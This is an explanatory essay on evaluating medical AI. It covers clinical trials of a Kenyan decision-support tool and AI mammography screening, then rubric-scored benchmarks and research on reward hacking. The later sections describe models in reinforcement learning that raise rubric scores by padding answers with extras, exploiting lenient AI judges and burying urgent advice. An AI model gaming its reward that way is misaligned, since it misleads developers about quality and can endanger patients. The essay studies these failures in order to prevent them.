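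The study's figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. But when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, only 4.3% of respondents in the group without AI said they weren't feeling better. About 60% of patients didn't respond. If those who did were typical, more than nine in ten patients whose treatment contained an error felt better anyway. Many coughs and fevers clear up whatever the clinician prescribes, and some of the errors, such as leaving out advice to the patient, may have done little harm.

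In the AI group, 3.8% weren't feeling better. The gap of half a percentage point could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size.

The raters saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer looks the same on paper as one who never asked. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without. But the raters also found fewer wrong medications in the AI group, which longer notes can't easily explain.

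Physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Since the raters didn't know who had the tool, random disagreement would be more likely to hide a real improvement than to create a false one.

Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, a larger improvement than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference. A language model had already checked the AI group's notes during the visits, so clinicians may have learned to write what such a model looks for.

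Many clinicians ignored the alerts at first. Penda began tracking how often each clinician's visits ended with a red alert unresolved, told clinicians how they ranked and coached them. This "left in red" rate fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software ran silently. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, before the coaching, so the way Penda introduced the tool seems to have mattered.

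A clinician might clear an alert by adding a sentence to the note without changing the treatment. Still, the final colour of treatment alerts tended to match the physicians' ratings. The physicians found errors in 68% of visits where the treatment alert stayed red and in 34% of those where it ended green. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the figures were 29% and 31%, so Penda could not use a red alert to judge whether a clinician had ordered the right tests.

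### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool with patients' health as the main outcome. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days.

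Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used AI.

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the tool again improved the ratings, raising the odds of a better rating by about 70% for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favours AI, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduced treatment failures.

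The trial also measured several specific decisions and found no clear improvement in antibiotic or malaria prescriptions or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. These measures depend less than the ratings do on the general impression a note makes, so the results weaken the case that higher ratings meant better care. Clinicians with AI did spend about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, while the language model cost $0.04 per patient.

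### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw percentages slightly favour care without AI, but the adjusted odds ratio favours AI. This can happen when one group includes more patients from clinics where treatment fails more often. In the invented example below, AI does better at each clinic but worse overall.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
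| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

Most of the AI group came from Clinic A, which has the higher failure rate, perhaps because its patients are sicker. This raises the AI group's overall failure rate. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

The Kenyan trial was similarly uneven because the researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI. The uneven numbers are therefore a likely reason for the reversal, although the paper doesn't discuss it. A few busy clinicians with unusually many failures could also have affected the raw percentages more than the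 adjusted result.

The adjusted figure is the better guide because the trial's design called for that comparison. But the trial recorded only 196 treatment failures, fewer than two per clinician, so the result depends heavily on how the statistical model handles differences between clinicians.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, an odds ratio of about 0.5. The interval of 0.55 to 1.08 excludes that value, so the tool probably doesn't halve failures. But the interval includes effects from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. The researchers call any benefit "probably modest", but a reduction near the favourable end of that range would matter a great deal to a network with 400,000 visits a year.

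Agweyu and colleagues partly attribute the uncertainty to fewer failures than expected, but the failure rate without AI was 2.0%, as their calculation had assumed. They had been optimistic in assuming the tool would halve that rate. In the earlier study, the tool prevented 13% of treatment errors. Even if every failure resulted from a treatment error, the same reduction would lower the failure rate only to about 1.75%. The researchers couldn't have used the 13% figure in their plans, because the trial started four days after the earlier study ended.

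The short gap may also have reduced the difference between the groups. Some clinicians who did not have AI in the trial had probably used it in the earlier study and could have kept good habits they learned from it. During that study, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which suggests the clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians from the two groups also worked side by side and could share advice.

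### Advice lost on the way to a decision

The Kenyan trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The reviewers judged the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. In at least 484 of the other 716, the clinician must have followed some or all of the advice, since clinicians ignored it in only 232 cases. Partly following an alert evidently left important problems unsolved. For instance, a clinician might order the blood test that the alert recommends but still prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic.

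Some clinicians may have had good reasons that the notes didn't show, but 716 is a large number. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so its results reflect ordinary use, and the tool may be able to achieve more with more coaching.

People who consult a chatbot directly can benefit even less from its knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain one or two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

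The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. Participants who used the same chatbots named one less than 34.5% of the time, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot. The chatbots alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. Their users chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without a chatbot.

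Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with incomplete information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Second, many users failed to pick the right suggestion. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. About a third of these were right, and the conditions users chose were right only slightly more often.

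The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests would not have predicted these results. For each scenario, the researchers selected matching questions in the style of medical licensing exams. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the scores were also higher, and they were only weakly related to the real participants' scores. A developer who relied on either test could release a chatbot without discovering that the public struggles to use it.

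The participants weren't ill, and somebody in real pain might describe it more fully. The three models are now old, and newer ones may generate better questions. These are reasons to repeat the experiment with current models and real users rather than to assume the problem has gone away.

### More cancers found, and fewer missed?

The strongest evidence that AI can help patients in routine care comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for radiologists to examine and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

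Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But the number of cancers found is a weak measure of success, because some breast cancers grow too slowly to ever harm the woman, and treating them exposes her to surgery or drugs for no benefit. A system could raise the count by finding more of these cancers without finding any more of the dangerous ones.

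The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's normal screening result and before her next screening is due, is a better test. These cancers tend to be aggressive. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers sooner, fewer should appear between screenings, but finding more harmless ones would not change the number.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI screening is not much worse than standard screening, which the researchers had defined in advance as no more than 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval is 18% more, so AI screening narrowly met that limit.

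The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, which fits Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference this small would often occur by chance. The university also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present this only as a description of the two groups.

Sensitivity, or recall, did improve significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. In this trial, the missed cases are the interval cancers:

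sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

These percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more cancers found, but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings. If AI had found the same 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore doesn't depend on preventing interval cancers.

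The other extra cancers may have been harmless, or the next screening might have found them anyway, in which case finding them two years earlier could still help. Most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which fits either explanation. Longer follow-up should help distinguish between these explanations, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers for later screenings to find.

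The interval cancer rate is a better surrogate endpoint than the number of cancers found, but even a clear fall in it would not prove that fewer women die. Treatment cures many interval cancers, and some women die of cancers that screening found. A woman diagnosed earlier may also know about her cancer for longer without living any longer.

A screening programme can benefit from AI even if survival doesn't improve. Breast radiologists are in short supply, and in the screening trial AI reduced their reading work without increasing false alarms. If a health system accepts the 20% margin, it has good evidence that AI would let it do the same job with far less radiologist time. AI Consult has no comparable result, because Penda introduced it to improve care, not to save work. Visits with the tool took about three minutes longer in the 2025 study, although the median visit in the AI Consult trial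 lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

### Are patient outcomes a fair test?

Bilal Mateen, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care". He estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. His paper similarly estimates that it would take more than 100,000 people to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays.

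A rough calculation supports him. A trial would need about 134,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 2.0% to about 1.75% described above, if it made the same allowance as the Kenyan trial for differences between clinicians. Requiring proof of better outcomes from every tool could therefore keep useful ones out of clinics for years.

Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a sound that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold might have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial could have recorded a success on its main outcome even though the defect had been missed. One case can't show how often the tool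 helps.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of their health. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Patients may have been satisfied because they left with a drug, whether or not they needed it. A clinic that measured health by how few patients sought care elsewhere could reward unnecessary prescriptions.

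These are good reasons to choose outcomes carefully, but physicians' ratings still aren't a safe replacement. Before CAST, doctors also had a plausible explanation and a measure that was improving. A decision-support tool is less likely than a heart drug to kill patients directly, but it can lead to unnecessary tests, distract staff or give bad advice that somebody follows. In the Kenyan trial, physicians attributed no harm to the AI. The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, but its discussion says the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. There were six deaths and 27 hospital stays in the trial.

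A trial of more than 100,000 people is difficult but possible. MASAI enrolled nearly 106,000 women in 20 months, partly because a screening programme already invited them for regular mammograms. Penda has enough visits to reach 134,000 in about four months, but the trial's staff had to get consent from each patient and phone them twice. A larger trial might be affordable if it could use reliable records of deaths and hospital stays that others already collect.

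Researchers could also focus on the patients the tool is most likely to help. In the 2025 study, AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 32% in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, twice the overall figure. A trial limited to such visits would need fewer patients, but the software would have to hide serious warnings from half of the clinicians. Hiding them is hard to defend once they have proved mostly sound. In the silent group of the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the software had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see.

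The tool's low price also affects how much proof a clinic should require. If AI Consult prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one costs about $8 in language model fees. Even if the true effect is a tenth as large, the cost is about $80. These figures leave out the cost of building the tool, training staff and any extra time with patients. A clinic could reasonably adopt the tool on current evidence while continuing to measure outcomes, but it shouldn't tell patients that the tool has made them healthier.

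Whatever outcome researchers choose, they need a comparison group. HealthDay (2026) reports a Chinese trial of decision-support software for kidney disease, though it doesn't describe the software as AI. Doctors at all 30 primary care centres received training from specialists, and some centres also got the software. Diagnosis rates rose by 21 percentage points at the centres with the software, which would have looked impressive without a comparison group. But they rose by 28 points at the centres with training alone, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

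Few studies of medical AI measure patients' health. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI that reads images taken where patients receive care, such as portable ultrasound scans. Thirteen studies reported effects on the process of care, such as time to diagnosis, four recorded what clinicians did as a result, and three reported only technical accuracy. None of the 20 measured patient outcomes. The median sensitivity was 93.6%, but 14 of the studies had a high or very high risk of bias.

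The review covers a narrow field and left out conventional mammography, so it doesn't describe medical AI as a whole. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of 417 publications on emergency and intensive care, cites some studies that did measure deaths, including one that linked a sepsis alert to lower hospital mortality. But it lists too little testing on new patients among the main obstacles to using these systems.

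The rarity of bad outcomes can't fully explain why so few studies measure them. Five of the 20 imaging studies were about tuberculosis and two were about deep vein clots. Both conditions are much more dangerous than most of the illnesses in the Kenyan clinics. Even a trial too small to detect a difference in deaths could record whether these patients started treatment sooner and how they were doing six months later.

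## Expert-written scoring criteria and how systems exploit them

Having professionals rate answers is too slow and expensive for most of the scoring that AI developers do. The 2025 study of AI Consult in Kenya needed 108 physicians to rate 5,666 visits, while a single training run of a small medical model can involve more than 150,000 answers. Developers therefore ask experts to write a rubric once, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model, called the judge, then checks every answer against the rubric.

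Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Rubrics for professional work now often use yes-or-no questions, which are the easiest for an AI judge to answer consistently.

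### From criteria to a score

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 finance and law tasks with 19,356 scoring criteria. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They based the tasks on their own work or on what clients ask them, and wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each.

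Each criterion had to cover a single point and be clearly true or false of any answer. The expert first chose one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a weight between −10 and +10. Negative weights are for things a good answer avoids, such as discussing a section of the tax code that doesn't apply. A second expert reviewed and edited the work. Finally, independent experts marked whether they agreed with each criterion, and agreement was 93.9%. This check can expose bad criteria but not missing ones, because the independent experts saw only the existing criteria.

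To score an answer, a program gives the AI judge the question, the answer and the criteria. The AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the program does the arithmetic:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total positive weight

If an answer meets a criterion with a negative weight, the scoring program subtracts those points from the total the answer has earned. Benchmarks usually report a score below zero as zero.

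In an invented case, a man asks a chatbot about chest pain spreading to his left arm. The expert writing the scoring criteria gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance now and 3 points for each of six minor things: telling him not to drive, telling him to sit and rest, explaining what can cause chest pain, describing possible hospital tests, recommending a healthier diet and suggesting he list his medicines. The points total 28.

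| Answer | Usual score | Score if ambulance, driving and rest form one group |
|---|---|---|
| A: ambulance, no driving, rest | 16/28 (57%) | 16/28 (57%) |
| B: all six minor points but no ambulance | 18/28 (64%) | 12/28 (43%) |
| C: everything except the warning not to drive | 25/28 (89%) | 12/28 (43%) |

Under the usual formula, B beats A even though B could lead to the man's death, because the diet advice and other extras make up for leaving out the ambulance. PRBench defines a critically important criterion as one without which the answer would fail, but the formula can't express that, because points from other criteria can offset the loss. The median legal task in PRBench has 17 criteria. If one were worth 10 points and the other 16 were worth 3 each, an answer that missed only the critical one would still score 48/58, or 83%.

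The expert could put A ahead of B by making the ambulance criterion worth more than 12 points, but the weight needed grows with every minor criterion added. A 10-point penalty for leaving out the ambulance would cut B to 8/28. However, PRBench tells its experts not to penalise the same mistake twice.

Another solution is to group points. In the last column of the table, the points about the ambulance, driving and resting form one item worth 16 points, which an answer earns only if it covers all three. B then falls below A, but C, a good answer with one omission, now scores no better than B. Experts should group only points that are of little use without each other, and the warning about driving would probably be better as a separate item.

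### What four benchmarks measure

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and 34 consensus criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), recent evaluations of leading models on HealthBench penalise longer answers. Newer scores may therefore not be comparable with older ones.

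The best models in the original PRBench tests scored 51% in finance and 50% in law. The lower figures in the paper's abstract, 39% and 37%, cover only the harder half of the tasks. Scores have since risen. In October 2026, Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first in law with 61.6%, and Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* ranked it first in finance with 59.5%. These rankings appear to use the full set of tasks, since GPT-5 Pro's 49.9% in the law ranking matches the paper's top legal score.

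OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 48.4% in law, about the same as the company's much older o3. It may be no better at legal questions, or it may give answers that lawyers would prefer but that contain fewer of the listed points; the score doesn't show which. A score of 61.6% also doesn't mean that a lawyer could use about six answers in ten, because the missing points might be trivial in one answer and essential in another.

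Rubrics are more informative when evaluators break the score down. Akyürek and colleagues grouped related criteria and found that GPT-5 scored 0.64 on a cluster about corporate and international tax law, while Grok-4 scored 0.16. A tax lawyer choosing between the two models would learn more from this than from the overall ranking. But the tasks and rubrics are public, so developers could train on them. Scale AI keeps a private set to watch for this.

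*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used software to derive its criteria from finished work instead of asking experts to write them. A language model read documents by Chinese finance professionals, from a collection of 1,723 covering 57 occupations, and made a quality a criterion if at least 60% of the documents for an occupation showed it. Four AI judges then scored human and AI work on 20 tasks. The human documents averaged 73.7 out of 100, and three AI agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance. No practitioner checked the criteria or the scores.

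The human-written documents were real work by people in the relevant jobs, yet they missed about a quarter of the points. Some of them may have been poor, but the 60% rule also selects what is common, which isn't always good. If most analysts' reports include a standard paragraph on risk that nobody reads, the rule makes that paragraph a criterion and filters out an original insight that made one report valuable.

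GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, uses blind comparisons instead of adding up criteria. Professionals choose the better of two finished pieces of work on the same task, one by a person and one by an AI system, without knowing which is which. The benchmark covers 44 occupations in nine industries, and 220 of its tasks are public. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses those tasks to rank AI models by blind comparisons and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. An Elo rating shows which model's work wins more often but not whether any of it was good enough to use.

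A professional who compares whole documents can consider mistakes that no criterion covers, and can mark down an answer for making its conclusion hard to find. But the choice alone doesn't show what was wrong with the losing document, and a hurried reader may prefer a polished memo even if it cites an invented case. GDPval also requires a professional's time for every new comparison, while an AI judge can reuse a rubric indefinitely.

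| Benchmark | Source of the standard | Who judges | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians' criteria | AI judge | Points covered in a reply to a health question |
| PRBench | Finance and law experts' criteria | AI judge | Points covered in a reply to a professional question |
| FinProBench | Criteria that software took from real documents | Four AI judges | Resemblance to typical documents in the occupation |
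| GDPval | The professional's own judgement | Professionals | Preference between two finished pieces of work |

All four benchmarks measure the output, not the consequences of using it. HealthBench can't measure whether a patient followed the advice or recovered. An investment report could meet every FinProBench criterion and still recommend a share that collapses a month later. A professional who picks the better contract in GDPval never has to enforce it.

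### How far to trust an AI judge

Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. Many report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For PRBench, two experts and several AI models marked answers to 101 tasks. The chosen AI judge, o4-mini, had an average F1 of 0.80 against the experts, compared with 0.81 for the experts against each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its judge, which scored 0.62 against physicians' verdicts on HealthBench's consensus criteria, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but in both the AI judge agreed with experts almost as well as a human expert did.

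This is a modest achievement, because the experts themselves often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two PRBench experts scored 0.59. The AI judge's average can also hide a weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was least reliable at recognising when an answer is too long or too detailed for the person who asked, and reward hacking often produces such answers. On criteria about how complex a response should be, it scored 0.45, while physicians scored 0.57.

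An imperfect AI judge may still be good enough for a benchmark. If its mistakes are roughly random, they tend to cancel out over thousands of criteria, and the ranking of models stays about the same. But the mistakes don't cancel out when developers use the same judge to train a model, because training rewards the model for producing whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

### Mistakes by the AI judge

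In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, this encourages any behavior that raises the score, whether or not the experts who wrote the rubric wanted it. Reward hacking, a case of Goodhart's law, occurs when the model raises its score while moving away from what the score was meant to measure.

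Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes of reward hacking. The AI judge may give credit for a point that the answer doesn't make, or it may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used a weak AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models stronger than either judge then marked the same answers against the same criteria, so any disagreement came from the judging, not the rubric.

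On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%, so a developer might reasonably have chosen the cheaper one. At regular intervals during training, the researchers also checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. With GPT-4o-mini, all three panel members rejected 39% of this new credit early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

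Some new credit would be wrong even without reward hacking, because an AI judge will sometimes change its verdict on a borderline point from no to yes. The rise from 39% to 65% is therefore stronger evidence of reward hacking than either figure alone. The rise was about as large in tests with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to the smallest model.

Developers who watched only the training score would have missed the problem, because the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, which the researchers scored with a different AI judge, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger AI judge kept nearly all of its improvement.

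The mistakes were of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers. The AI judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. In the first kind, a criterion might require the answer to advise stopping a drug *and* calling a doctor, and an answer that advises only stopping the drug might pass. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions, so a better AI judge reduces all three kinds without eliminating any.

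### Gaps in the rubric

Even an AI judge that applies the rubric well can favour worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original model with the one trained on medical questions using the stronger AI judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

The panel also rated both models on a scale from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02. The answers had become longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

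The contents of the rubrics suggest why. By the researchers' count, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% went to criteria for being correct or avoiding something. Training raised the model's success rate on the first kind from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its rate on the second kind slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. An expert can list the facts an answer needs fairly quickly, but nobody can list every way it might be false, padded or beside the point.

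The panel's preference for the original model calls for some caution, because the panel's instructions favoured the kind of answer that model gave. When judging without a rubric, the panel was told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medicine, but a physician might have accepted some padding in return for a more complete answer. The loss of factual correctness is harder to excuse, although here too the errors were counted by AI models.

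Software had also written the training rubrics, and careful physicians might leave fewer gaps. HealthBench's physician-written rubric is less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on criteria that an answer meets by including something and 22.5% on other criteria. But Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern of gains and losses on HealthBench, so physician-written criteria probably reduce the problem without solving it.

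If the AI judge is too generous, developers can use a stronger one. In the medical runs, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the stronger judge, compared with 2.26 points with the weaker one. To prevent the remaining decline, developers would have to change the rubric or how they calculate a score from it.

### Making up for the critical point

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the usual weighted sum contributes to the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's own criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers call appropriateness and did not use in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

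One test question was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters, several pages of text, and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One required that the answer not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

The training method helps to explain this. For each question the model wrote eight answers, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. If a small model seldom makes the right decision about urgency, all eight may get it wrong. When that happens, training favours the answers that mention the most extras, so the model learns to add them.

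Grouping rewards the model much more for completing the important advice than for adding an isolated extra. In the chest pain example, telling the man to rest adds 3 points under the usual formula, whatever else the answer says. In the group of three, it adds points only when the answer also includes the other two items. If 10% of the model's answers include both, learning to mention rest adds an average of 1.6 points (16 × 10%). If 90% do, it adds 14.4.

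The researchers tried several ways of turning the same rubrics into a training score. In one, they sorted each question's criteria into two to five groups, rewrote each group as a short description and added a failure clause. This clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes an answer fail the whole group whatever else it contains.

| How training scored the answers | HealthBench score | Appropriateness |
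|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Usual weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria worth three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups with the original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall mark after reading the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Heavier rubric weights and shorter answers barely helped. A shorter answer can still devote its space to extras. The heavier weights came with other changes, such as no credit for formatting, but the model could still earn each point separately.

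Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, which is good evidence that adding up the scores caused some of the damage. The AI judge did just as well without groups when it read the whole list and gave one mark from 1 to 10. A developer could try that first, since it requires no new rubric, although a single mark makes it harder to see why an answer scored badly.

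The best version recovered only about 38% of the lost appropriateness. Scores still add up across groups, so the model could raise its score by writing more. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Two AI judges that were not given the rubric disagreed about whether its answers were better than the untrained model's.

Grouping the criteria also makes judging harder, because an AI judge must then decide whether several things are all true at once. The most common mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting a partly met requirement as fully met. A program could instead collect a separate verdict on each criterion and then group the verdicts.

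Training the same model to imitate example answers worked better than any of these rewards. It raised the model's appropriateness score to 66.3, though its score on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points. Each example was the best of six answers by rubric score. Picking the best of six gives far less opportunity to exploit a rubric than training against it for hundreds of rounds, which may partly explain the better result. The quality of the examples must also have mattered.

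The untrained model scored only 26.6 on HealthBench because its cautious answers left out most of what physicians wanted, so it wasn't necessarily a better adviser than the trained ones. Appropriateness is also a rubric score, calculated with the same kind of weighted sum. It is more trustworthy here mainly because the model never trained on those criteria.

Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and AI models rather than clinicians judged the answers. A larger model might get the critical point right more often and rely less on extras, or it might be better at finding weaknesses in the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with the usual sum lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and general conversation but raised it by 16 points in writing tasks, and the researchers can't yet explain why. Neither study trained a model on finance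 or law. A legal memo is partly a piece of writing and partly a set of critical points, so the same training could raise or lower its appropriateness.

Developers can look for this weakness before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and checked how the score changed. Under the usual sum, naming one more item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, and recommending a risky, unnecessary test did not lower it. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. With the rewritten groups, recommending the unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points, but deleting the most important advice still lowered it by only 2.2. That small penalty may help explain why even the best-scoring version of training left the model's answers less appropriate than before.

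## How domain experts should take part in setting objectives

Physicians who write a rubric for a medical chatbot can describe a good answer, but by then the developer has usually decided what the chatbot is for and what data it learns from. Domain experts, people trained and experienced in the field where a system will be used, can help more if they start before those choices are final. They also need to stay involved after launch.

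### What experts add at each stage

Suppose a hospital asks for a model that will reduce readmissions, meaning return stays soon after discharge. Developers who take the request literally may count every patient who doesn't come back as a success. A ward nurse would point out that some of those patients died at home and others should have come back sooner. The goal is recovery, and she can tell the developers which return stays result from poor care and which are part of a patient's treatment.

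Experts also know how records are created, which matters when developers choose a label. A bank's database may list a loan as up to date because the borrower is paying, or because staff gave a struggling borrower more time. A credit officer would separate the two, but a developer working alone could easily train a model to treat both as good loans.

Some errors ruin a piece of work whatever else it gets right. A lawsuit filed after the legal deadline usually fails, however good the argument. A developer who doesn't know this may grade a legal memo on twenty equally weighted criteria, with the deadline as one of them, so a memo with the wrong date could still score 95%. A lawyer can list the errors that should fail the whole memo.

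Experts also know what staff will do with an alert, which should determine the risk level that triggers one. Developers without that knowledge may flag every case with a risk above 50%, which treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad.

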